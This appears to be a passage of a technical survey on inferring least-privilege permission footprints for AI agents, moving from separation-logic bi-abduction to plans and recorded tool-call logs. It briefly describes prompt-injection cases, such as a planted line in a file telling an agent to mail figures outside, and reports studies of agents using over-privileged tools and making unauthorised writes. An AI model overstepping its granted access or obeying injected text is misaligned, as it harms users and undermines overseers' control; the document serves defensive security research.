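Zilberstein and colleagues infer the larger footprint by using bi-abduction for sequential commands and tri-abduction for branches. Tri-abduction looks for one anti-frame that supplies what both branches need, with a separate frame for each branch. Here the anti-frame is the two cells, and each branch's frame is the cell it doesn't touch. Tri-abduction also solves problems that bi-abduction can't solve in either direction. For example, if one branch needs a cell at X followed by a list segment from Y to Z, and the other needs a segment from X to Y followed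 by a cell at Y, tri-abduction finds that two linked cells satisfy both.

An analyser can then reuse summaries between proving safety and finding bugs. If a library function has two possible outcomes, a safety proof uses the whole triple, and a search for bugs replaces one outcome with ⊤. For procedures with no loops or branches, the same summary works for both unchanged. Pulse's summaries can be reused in this way too. Its formulas contain no lists, so its bi-abduction finds exact solutions, in which the two sides of the entailment are equal, and its triples can be read in either logic.

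Proving correctness and finding bugs still require different treatment of loops. To cover every length of list, the analysis needs a loop invariant. An invariant can't guarantee that the loop ends, so the triple has to allow for a run with no outcome and can't prove that a bug occurs. To find bugs, the analysis has to run the loop a fixed number of times, as Pulse does. Zilberstein and colleagues demonstrate their algorithms on two small examples, so it is unclear how well tri-abduction would work on millions of lines of code.

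How large a footprint should be depends on its use. A caller that relies on the frame rule to keep its other data intact needs a bound on everything the procedure can touch, and so does an administrator who grants permissions in advance and doesn't want the program to stop halfway. For `nondet_example`, that bound must include both cells. A programmer who wants to know whether a crash is real needs only one run that reaches it and the memory that run used. By default, Infer now infers footprints of individual runs, so a procedure may touch cells that appear in none of its summaries.

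## Inferring an agent's footprint from its task or plan

Bi-abduction works through a program's text, which an AI agent may not have. But some text exists before the agent starts. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for applying program analysis to agents, lists prompts, tool schemas, policies and workflow structure as things to check in advance. Many agents also propose a plan, the sequence of tool calls they intend to make. A plan closely resembles the straight-line code on which bi-abduction works best. If every tool had a small triple, as `free` does, an analyser could go through the plan and collect what the plan needs.

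Existing work covers parts of this problem. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a Hoare-style contract `{P} tool {Q}` to each tool that a language model can call. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to learn the preconditions and effects of tools from observable evidence, because earlier work usually assumed they were already written down. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives each agent role a footprint and passes it no state from outside that footprint, but people write the domain descriptions.

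*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) comes closest to separation logic. It sketches certificates that mention only the resources an action reads and writes, with frame rules for fitting them into a larger context, but it doesn't include abduction. Nobody seems to have published a version of bi-abduction for agent tools, so the example below was constructed to see how far the method carries over.

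### A three-step plan

A user asks an agent to read sales.csv, write a summary to report.md, and email the summary to finance. Suppose the three tools have these triples:

```
{p ↦ c}                 t := read(p)   {p ↦ c ∧ t = c}
{p ↦ –}                 write(p, s)    {p ↦ s}
{p ↦ c * may_send(a)}   email(p, a)    {p ↦ c * sent(a, c)}
```

A file p with contents c corresponds to a memory cell, and `–` means the file may have any contents or not exist yet. The formula `may_send(a)` is the right to send one message to address a. The email tool uses up this right and leaves `sent(a, c)`, which records that a message with contents c was sent to a. In section 2, Raza and Gardner similarly treated unused memory addresses as a resource that a program must hold before it can allocate memory.

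We now run bi-abduction over the plan, starting from `emp`. S stands for the initial contents of sales.csv, and r for the text the model writes.

```
1. t := read(sales.csv)
   state:       emp
   anti-frame:  sales.csv ↦ S
   frame:       emp

2. write(report.md, r)
   state:       sales.csv ↦ S
   anti-frame:  report.md ↦ –
   frame:       sales.csv ↦ S

3. email(report.md, finance)
   state:       sales.csv ↦ S * report.md ↦ r
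   anti-frame:  may_send(finance)
   frame:       sales.csv ↦ S
```

By the last step the report is already in the state, so only the right to send a message is missing. Collecting the anti-frames gives the triple for the whole plan:

```
{sales.csv ↦ S * report.md ↦ – * may_send(finance)}
   plan
{sales.csv ↦ S * report.md ↦ r * sent(finance, r)}
```

The footprint is two files and one outgoing message. By the frame rule, the plan leaves every other file, the inbox and the calendar unchanged. Only `read` uses sales.csv, so permission to read that file is enough. Granting permissions tool by tool would have given the agent access to every file and every address.

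The method works here because the plan is fixed and names its objects, and each tool does what its triple describes. Small changes to the example can make the method fail.

### A script without a specification

Suppose the agent runs a shell script, `clean.sh`, on report.md before mailing it, and nobody has written a triple for the script.

Abductor would assume that the script changes nothing, so the footprint would still be two files and one message. Pulse would discard its information about report.md, because the script received that file as an argument, and would add the script to its list of skipped calls. It would still treat sales.csv and the rest of the disk as unchanged.

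A shell script can open any file that the user's account can open, and it can usually reach the network too. Setting a limit requires an upper bound on what the script might do. Neither Abductor's assumption, which suited proofs about pointers, nor Pulse's, which suited a search for bugs with few false alarms, provides one. An administrator who reads "two files and one message" and approves the plan also approves whatever is in `clean.sh`. Comparing every tool call with the footprint wouldn't help much, because the script opens files without making tool calls.

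The only safe assumption about an unseen script is that it touches everything it can reach, so its footprint is the whole account. A smaller footprint requires analysing or confining the script. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes analysing the scripts in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load. The analyser reads each script without running it and replaces values with summaries, such as a pattern for a file path. It then computes an over-approximation of the script's effects and checks that they stay within the capabilities the skill declares.

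Confinement means running the script in a sandbox that contains only report.md. The frame is then correct because the operating system enforces it, and a script that needs another file fails. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes AgentBound, which confines tool-server processes in this way.

### One file under two names

If report.md is a link to sales.csv, writing the summary destroys the sales figures, even though the analysis had put sales.csv in the frame of that step.

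The triple for the plan is still true, but its precondition has a star between the two files, so it doesn't apply to a disk on which they are one file. The search for anti-frames treated different names as different files, as it does with pointers. In a program, the analyser checks this when it reaches the caller. A plan has no caller, so somebody has to compare the precondition with the actual disk. A permission list that names files has the same weakness, since permission to write report.md is now permission to overwrite sales.csv.

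The remedy is to resolve names to actual objects. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that does this before it authorises an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object, because someone could change the link in between. Email addresses need similar care, since "finance" may be a mailing list that forwards messages outside the company.

### Files older than 30 days

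Suppose the user writes "delete files older than 30 days". The footprint is a condition on files, and the plan contains no file names.

A footprint can include an unknown number of files, just as `list(x)` describes any number of cells. But pointers in memory determine which cells belong to a list, whereas whether a file is old depends on its date and the current time. A file can enter the footprint overnight without anybody touching it, so a list of files that the user approves on Monday may be wrong on Tuesday.

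The deletion also breaks the frame rule. Suppose we describe its effect on a folder that contains a single old file:

`{a.log ↦ old} delete_old() {a.log ↦ none}`

The frame rule would let us add `b.log ↦ old` to both sides and conclude that b.log survives, which is false. The tool behaves like the command in section 1 that sets every allocated cell to zero. A correct triple needs the whole folder in its precondition, because the tool must at least read the date of every file in it.

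The whole folder is a poor limit for a deletion because it includes the new files. A better limit would allow each deletion only if the file is more than 30 days old at that moment. That requires a check while the agent is running, and somebody must still decide whether the 30 days count from the file's creation or its last change.

### A plan revised halfway

Suppose the agent opens sales.csv and finds a note that the March figures are in returns.csv. It adds a step to read that file.

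Bi-abduction can handle late discoveries in a program by moving the anti-frame back to the precondition, because the analysis finishes before the program runs. With an agent, the run has already started. The analyser can continue from the current state and find `returns.csv ↦ –` missing, but this can no longer be an assumption about the start. It has to be a request for more permission, which somebody must grant or refuse.

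The text that changed the plan may also come from an attacker. A line in sales.csv might tell the agent to send the figures to an outside address, a trick known as prompt injection. An analyser that inferred the revised plan's footprint would include that address because the plan needs it. Inference cannot determine whether the agent should have access to what its plan needs.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) starts from a task contract that the user has approved. Before acting on a new or changed subgoal, the agent must submit a structured description of it and program-checkable evidence that the new course is no broader than the one already authorised. The scheme doesn't infer authority from free text. If a model turns the user's request into a contract, the user or a trusted service must approve it. Zhou and Zhang suggest first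 granting limited access for exploration, then letting the agent plan from what it finds, and treating any extension as a separate request.

### Predicting permissions from the request

Systems for this usually use a language model to predict the permissions from the user's request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a permission gate for office agents on 600 task descriptions from an imaginary company with six departments. Each description is labeled with the smallest set of permissions the task needs, drawn from 15 that include reading a database and sending email outside the company.

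The gate grants a permission only if the agent's department is entitled to it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

Noyan gives each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, then computes the share of the total weight that the gate withholds. Department roles alone withhold 27.9%, and adding the classifier raises this to 84.4%.

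The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it also counts permissions that the gate should have granted, so a gate that refused everything would score 100%. In the same test, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable classifier must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both requirements.

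At the same thresholds, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for the small classifier. But it gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the classifier. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark in which frontier models also made both kinds of error when asked to infer permissions before a run.

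A predicted permission set can include permissions the agent doesn't need and omit ones it does, whereas over- and under-approximations each err in only one direction. The prediction therefore doesn't show that the agent needs every permission in the set, or that it needs no others.

Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the list of permissions. One permission, to read databases, accounts for a quarter of the unneeded grants, and it covers both sensitive and harmless data. With this list, the sales plan would need permission to read files and send email, a much larger footprint than two files and one message.

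### Limits from the wording of a task

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, want the limit to include the details. OAuth is the standard by which a user lets one service act on an account at another. It can give an agent permission to make transfers, but not permission to transfer $100 to Bob and nothing else. Their system, PAuth, derives the narrower permission from the task. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, provided the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the request like this:

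1. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, cuts this program down to the parts that determine a single call. For Chase, what remains is a transfer to the user's Citi account, for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, on condition that the balance is over 1,000.
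3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi signs its answer, so the agent can't alter it.
4. The agent requests the transfer. If the balance was $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

The specification in step 2 closely resembles an inferred precondition. PreGen turned the tests that lead to a line of code into requirements, and PAuth does the same for the tests that lead to a call. The specification also restricts the values in the call, which a footprint doesn't. Because each bank derives its own specification from the signed text, a compromised agent can't set its own limits.

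Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They added 634 calls that deviate from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and asked the user about them. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, PAuth let all 100 through.

With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through. The other 29 were ambiguous, such as a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", or pointed to a file for the details. Sharma and colleagues count the resulting questions to the user as correct behaviour, because the wording doesn't specify what the agent should do. That is reasonable, but people often write such requests, so 71% is probably the better guide to how often PAuth would run without interrupting the user. Sharma and colleagues also assume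 that the bank's model translates the task correctly. It did for all 100, but they call the benchmark tasks favourable.

PAuth assumes that any value a language model produces during the run can't match the specification. The sales report would therefore need the user's approval, because a model writes its text. So would the recipient, if the address for finance were only in a contacts file. The restricted Python also has no loops, so the translating model has to write out repeated steps one by one. The restricted Python can filter a list, which would be enough for "delete files older than 30 days" if the tool accepted the whole list in one call. If the tool deletes one file per call, the program would need to contain the right number of calls before anyone knows how many old files there are.

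### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even with a good limit in place, an agent can use more authority than its task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often this happens in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, and any one of the tools can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, because an agent is right to use a higher-privilege tool when the task needs it.

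In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, which validates changes and sends notifications. The powerful tools include one that writes directly to the employee database.

Ordinary tools fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

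GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single ordinary tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. Agents were also much more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on users or systems they didn't need to.

The tools were simulated, and newer models have since appeared. *FORTIS* (2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them which tools are more privileged or asking them to prefer less privilege. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* summarises the *FORTIS* finding as substantial over-privilege, so the problem persists in newer models.

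### Showing the planner what permissions cost

To prefer the less powerful option, an agent has to know which one that is. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving the planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions, a price for each permission. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

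Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is:

`price = (1 / (1 − φ)) × total power of the borrowed permissions`

Reading has power 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The factor in front depends on φ, the share of three properties that the session already has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel to the outside. The factor is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. No session may combine all three, so the system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

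In their example, a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It can access public issues, which count as untrusted input, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access opens a channel to the outside, which raises the factor to 3 and the total power to 4, so the charge for reading and writing together is 12 units a minute. If the agent reads first, borrows write access six minutes later, and returns both after another six minutes, the total charge is 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would bring the total to 240.

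These numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible, and nobody has yet tried the whole scheme on real agents. The budget limits how much an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent within its budget can still do harm, for example by disclosing a secret in seconds.

The proposal depends on whether planners respond to prices, and its authors say that this is an open question. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of it on the same 544 scenarios with eight models. They added a note to each tool description with the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, but didn't enforce anything. They also tried an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry tools at the same level before going higher. For Qwen3.5-397B,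 the model on which the notes had the largest effect, the results were:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes halved the rate of over-privileged tool use, as Yang and colleagues measure it, but the agent finished without a powerful tool in hardly more scenarios than before. With the notes, it typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and then used the powerful tool. The benchmark doesn't count this as over-privileged, although any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try. Three other models showed the same pattern. Irrelevant notes of the same length, about response times, didn't help any model,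 so the effect comes from the information about privilege.

Such rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B used a powerful tool too early in 12.9% of scenarios in this study, compared with 55.9% in the original study. A model with a low rate may also leave many tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool, but without the instruction it finished only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure.

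### Two adequate plans

Bi-abduction computes the footprint of the plan it receives. If the plan is more intrusive than the task requires, the footprint will be too, even when the inference is correct. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan.

They illustrate this with an agent that prepares a report from approved records. One plan processes the records locally, while another retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. If both produce an adequate report and the second needs all of its permissions, a tool that trims unused permissions would find nothing to remove, even though the task doesn't need most of those permissions.

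Zhou and Zhang would have the agent search for a plan π that satisfies two conditions. It must reach a set level of quality, and the permissions it requires, A(π), must lie within those already granted, G:

`A(π) ⊆ G`

If several plans qualify, the agent should compare what each one accesses and discloses. If none does, it can ask for more permission, offer a more modest result, or ask the user what they meant.

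Comparing plans can be hard, because one may need to read sensitive local files while another sends less sensitive data to a stranger. Calcagno and colleagues proved that a best anti-frame always exists for memory, but permissions often have no single best answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30 to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, there are several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. For Google the share is 3.2%. The competing sets always allow different operations. Risk levels don't settle which set is best, since Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and another that reaches 11. *Incomparable Minima* recommends showing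 the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

The order of steps also matters in *Conflux* (2026), because reading a document can restrict what an agent may do afterwards. An agent that reads an untrusted document may lose permission for a later sensitive action. It could avoid this by taking the action first or by reading the document in an isolated branch. *Conflux* treats this as a planning problem. It scores each plan by counting sensitive reads, irreversible effects, branches and new parties, and the best plan is the one with the lowest score in which every action is allowed when it occurs. The results cover a formal model of plans, not a language model that plans for itself.

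The two orders have the same footprint, since the agent reads the same document and performs the same action in both. A footprint doesn't record order, so checking it can't separate the permitted plan from the forbidden one.

### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

In the sales plan, reading sales.csv and sending a message to an agreed address are each harmless, but together they let the file's contents leave the disk. The star keeps two parts of the state from overlapping but doesn't restrict what passes between them. The postcondition `sent(finance, r)` doesn't specify how much of sales.csv is in r, because nobody can write a triple for how a language model composes a summary.

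The problem grows when several agents work together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that we must count what an agent can bring about through others as well as what it can do itself. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data might still be able to approve someone else's access. Parisel's method builds a graph of agents. It links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or they can talk directly, and if their combined reach across the organisation exceeds a threshold that the security team sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach in the graph. The method deliberately over-approximates, so a path in the graph doesn't prove that any agent would influence another.

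Agents can also exceed a limit together even when each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both make the purchase, so the user gets two items. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on combined permissions as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. The other is enforcement while the agent runs.

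Noyan's experiment helps to explain why the two go together. The gate's third component is a set of rules against dangerous pairs of permissions. One rule withdraws the right to make web requests from an agent that can also read a database, unless the agent belongs to the data department. When the classifier ran first, these rules never removed anything, because it had already withheld at least one permission from each forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it, and applied the rules to everything that a department's role allows. In three of the six departments, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks.

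Of the 57 tasks that the rules blocked, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair. The rules withdrew one permission before the task began because the role included both. Noyan proposes blocking an agent only when it has used one permission of a pair and then tries to use the other. In principle, this would let the 56 tasks run, but Noyan hasn't tested it because that requires a live agent that carries out its actions in sequence.

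## Inferring an agent's footprint from recorded runs

An agent that has done a job many times leaves traces, which are records of the tool calls it made in each run. An analyser can infer the job's footprint from them without a triple for every tool or a prediction from the wording of the request, because the traces contain the names of the files, accounts and addresses that the job involved.

### From a log to a limit

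Suppose the agent that writes the sales report has run in May and June:

```
May:   read(sales.csv)  write(reports/2026-05.md)  email(reports/2026-05.md, finance)
June:  read(sales.csv)  write(reports/2026-06.md)  email(reports/2026-06.md, finance)
```

An analyser can turn this log into a limit on later runs in five steps:

1. Log every tool call with its arguments.
2. Map each call to the resources it touched. The email call, for example, reads one file and sends a message to one address.
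3. Take the union over all runs. Here it contains sales.csv, the two reports and the address for finance.
4. Generalise the names to patterns. July's report will be `reports/2026-07.md`, which isn't in the union, so the analyser replaces the two report names with `reports/*`.
5. Enforce the result by refusing any later call that falls outside it, or by asking a person.

*AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a similar system. During a staging phase, users give the agent valid requests while the system records the agent's tool calls with their inputs and outputs. A policy generator then writes a separate access policy for each tool, and an enforcer applies the policies while the agent runs.

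The computation is much simpler than bi-abduction, since it is mostly a set union. The difficulty is that the limit will apply to runs that aren't in the log.

### Earlier systems that learned from behaviour

The approach is older than AI agents. In the 1990s, Michael Ernst and colleagues built Daikon, which runs a program on a set of tests and reports conditions that held every time, such as a variable never being negative. Each condition is a guess at an invariant, and one more test can refute it. In the same decade, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) that Unix programs made in normal use. They treated unfamiliar sequences as a possible sign of an intrusion.

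SELinux, a security module for Linux, has a permissive mode that lets forbidden accesses through and logs them. A companion tool, audit2allow, reads the log and writes rules that would allow the same accesses. *Aletheia* (2026) describes how researchers have also used "sandbox mining" to derive a sandbox's limits from the accesses they observed in Android apps and Linux containers.

Cloud companies offer similar tools. IAM Access Analyzer, in Amazon's AWS, reads up to 90 days of activity logs for a user or role and drafts a policy with the permissions used in that period. The AWS manual page *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* clearly explains what the draft leaves out.

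### Gaps in the log

The tool does not identify the actions behind data events, such as those that record operations on individual files in the storage service S3. The policy it generates for a role that constantly reads customer files could therefore lack permission to read them.

Another is `iam:PassRole`, the permission to give a role to an AWS service so that the service can act with it. The logs don't track this action, so it never appears in a generated policy. But using the policy generator through the AWS web console requires this permission, so an administrator who adopted an unedited policy generated from their own activity could no longer use the generator there.

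For some services, the tool detects only that the role used the service, so a person has to add the actions. The draft also contains placeholders for the names of individual resources. For the sales agent, this would be like inferring "reads files, writes files, sends email" and leaving a person to fill in which files and addresses.

AWS recommends analyzing the shortest possible period of logs because the tool then finishes sooner, but a shorter period is more likely to miss rare jobs. A log from June to August, for example, can't show what a role does when it closes the accounts in December.

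An agent's log of tool calls omits the files that a script such as `clean.sh` opens, because the script opens them without making tool calls. Recording system calls as well would capture file accesses on the agent's own machine, but not those on a remote server that the script contacts.

Some logs also rely on the agent's own reports. The system in *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) requires the source of each value in a tool call, for example whether an address came from the user's request or from an email the agent had read. It gets this information by instructing the agent's language model to report the source of every argument. The software checks whether a value appears in the source the model reported, but Sequeira and Iqbal concede that such checks reduce the dependence on the model without removing it.

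### The chance that the next run goes outside

Even a perfect log contains only what the agent did in the recorded runs, so it under-approximates what the agent can do, just as Pulse's summaries leave out paths that the analysis didn't follow. How much the log leaves out is partly a statistical question.

Suppose an administrator fixes a footprint and then watches n further runs, all of which stay inside it. If each run has a chance p of going outside, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no such run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100 and p = 5%, that is only 0.6%, so a p as high as 5% is hard to believe. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to exactly 5%:

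`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean runs and about 0.3% after 1,000. At 0.3%, an agent that runs 10,000 times a day could still go outside the footprint in up to 30 runs a day, and each of those would either fail or interrupt somebody. Lowering the bound to one run a day would take 30,000 clean runs.

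The clean runs must come after the administrator has fixed the footprint, because the runs used to build it are inside it by construction and can't test it. Those earlier runs can still be used to estimate how often a new run will go outside the footprint, by leaving out each run in turn and checking whether the others cover it. If 12 of 100 runs touched something that no other run touched, the chance that one more run will touch something new is about 12%.

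The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. A thousand runs of the same scheduled job are little help in predicting how the agent will handle its first unscheduled request. Even when Sequeira and Iqbal only paraphrased requests, without changing their goal, the agents looked up different things along the way and took values from different sources.

A change of model can matter even more, because models differ widely in how readily they use a more powerful tool than the task needs. A footprint learned from one model's runs may therefore be wrong for its successor, even if the task and tools stay the same. Attacks are also an exception, because someone who plants instructions in a file is trying to produce a run unlike the previous ones, and ordinary runs, however many, put no limit on the chance of such a run.

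### How often a learned limit refuses ordinary work

Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least-privilege tools to count wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as the attacks stopped. Agent-Sentry, which learns its limit from recorded runs, has been tested in a way that allows such an evaluation.

Up to three checks enforce the limit. Before each action with outside effects, a classifier compares the agent's call with calls from earlier runs, using 17 features such as which tools the agent has already used and whether the arguments came from a trusted source. It then allows the call, blocks it or passes it on. The second check compares doubtful calls with a list of recipients, accounts and similar values that appeared in earlier harmless runs. The list leaves out message texts and web addresses because they change too often. If the call is still in doubt, a language model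 compares it with the user's request.

Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs of seven agents, for tasks such as banking, shopping and managing code on GitHub. The main benchmark contained 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful prompt injections. A smaller one, with 126 harmless runs and 544 attacks, used hand-written tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. They also tried a version that replaces the trained classifier with rules. Averaged over the seven agents, the errors were:

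| Runs in the test | Harmless runs refused, classifier | Harmless runs refused, rules | Attacks let through, classifier | Attacks let through, rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same runs the system learned from | not tested | 0.2% | not tested | 5.6% |
| Other runs from the main benchmark | 3.6% | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Hand-written tasks, after learning from the main benchmark | 35.6% | 20.9% | 9.1% | 5.0% |

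The rule-based version refused almost none of the runs it had learned from, a tenth of new runs of the same kind, and a fifth of the hand-written tasks. The classifier did better than the rules on familiar work but worse on unfamiliar work.

Sequeira and Iqbal explain the last row partly by the style of the requests. In the hand-written tasks, a typical user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number comes from the file. In the main benchmark, users usually give at least one such detail themselves. An ordinary request that leaves these details to a file therefore looks like an attack to a system that has learned from the main benchmark. The hand-written tasks also involved new sequences of tools.

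The figures in the last row are rough because the shopping agent had only 11 harmless runs, of which the classifier allowed 5. A company with a busy agent would have far more data, and Sequeira and Iqbal suggest updating the system periodically with new traces. Updating should help with recurring work, but the first run of a new kind will still look suspicious. Because they replayed recorded runs, their test can't show what an agent would do after a refusal, such as trying another tool.

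### Two reports and an archive

In step 4 the analyser replaced `reports/2026-05.md` and `reports/2026-06.md` with `reports/*`. If the same folder contains `reports/archive.zip`, which holds ten years of customer data and which neither run touched, the agent now has permission to overwrite it and mail it to finance.

The narrower pattern `reports/2026-*.md` will stop the agent in January 2027. The pattern `reports/*.md` will keep working after that, but it also matches `reports/board-minutes.md`. All of these patterns fit both runs equally well, and no further successful run of the monthly job would show that `reports/*` is too broad. Showing that requires an example of a file the agent should not touch, and a log of ordinary work doesn't contain labelled examples of such files.

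Abductor similarly generalizes from two linked cells to a list of any length, but PostGen can then check the guess against the code and discard it if the procedure would crash. Too broad a permission doesn't make an agent crash, so it causes no problem until the agent makes a mistake or an attacker exploits it. When a pattern is too narrow, somebody notices as soon as the agent fails and probably widens it. Patterns that people correct only after complaints will therefore tend to get broader.

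A more useful experiment is to remove permissions. *Aletheia* describes a tool that does this for coding agents. The tool starts with the permissions that a rule in a code repository requests, builds one sandbox with all of them and others with individual permissions removed, and checks whether the agent completes the task in each. For the sales report, this would show that the agent can do its job without the archive.

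The method needs a task that is safe to repeat and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. It can mislead if two permissions are interchangeable. If an agent can fetch the figures from either a file or a database, removing one permission at a time makes both look unnecessary, but the agent fails if both are removed. The agent may also act differently on each run, so one success in a sandbox without a permission doesn't prove that the agent never needs it.

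### Touched is not permitted

Suppose that in June the agent also opened `salaries.csv`, which was in the same folder, and nobody noticed. Step 3 adds the file to the union, so from July the agent has official permission to read it. This happens even though the log was accurate and the analyser worked correctly, because a footprint learned from behaviour records what the agent touched, not what it was allowed to touch.

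Bi-abduction has a similar problem, since it infers a footprint for buggy code just as it does for correct code. But a programmer can read the code to find out why a strange precondition is there, whereas an entry in an agent's log may have no better explanation than that the model chose that call in that run.

Agents overstep their tasks often enough to matter. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests tool-using agents on tasks that include traps, such as ambiguous instructions, and checks their writes against a contract that defines what each task authorises. The agents made 421 unauthorised writes, and 170 (40%) of them were visible to outsiders. Excusing harmless bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read or commenting on a ticket the agent was working on, removed only 12 of the 421.

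*Task Success Is Not Enough* finds that agents can complete a task and still exceed the contract. An inference method that learns only from successful runs would still learn from these, and from runs in which an agent finished the job with a more powerful tool than it needed.

Dropping rare entries doesn't solve the problem either. If the analyser ignores anything that appeared in fewer than five runs, it drops `salaries.csv` from the footprint after a single visit, but it also drops a file that the agent needs once a year. An agent that reads `salaries.csv` every month will keep its access.

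Attacks are a more familiar version of the same risk. Sequeira and Iqbal labelled a recorded run benign if nothing the agent could read contained injected instructions. They knew which runs qualified because they had planted the instructions themselves in a benchmark, but a company that records live runs has no such labels. The definition also covers only attacks, so if an agent copies a colleague into a confidential message on its own initiative, the run counts as benign and the colleague's address may be added to the list of known recipients.

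The record can also include refused attempts. According to AWS, Access Analyzer reviews all events in the log, including denied actions. A refused attempt doesn't touch the resource, and it is weak evidence that the account should be allowed to perform the action.

Even if every entry in the list is legitimate, permission can depend on the task. In one of the benchmark's office tasks, the user asks the agent to email a contact named Lily. In another, the user asks it to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction tells it to email Lily with the attacker's text. A list of addresses must either include Lily's and let the attack through or exclude it and break the first task. Progent, a system that relies on written policies, refused 30.8% of the harmless runs on Sequeira and Iqbal's main benchmark, and they blame this problem for much of its trouble there. Agent-Sentry blocks the attack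 because the address came from data the agent had retrieved and the user hadn't asked for an email.

### Review by a person

The usual answer is to have someone check the learned policy before it takes effect. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) reviews research on mining access rules from logs and cites Guo and colleagues for the premise that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so people have to revise the result. AWS likewise presents its generated policy as a template that an administrator can edit by adding or removing permissions, naming resources and setting conditions.

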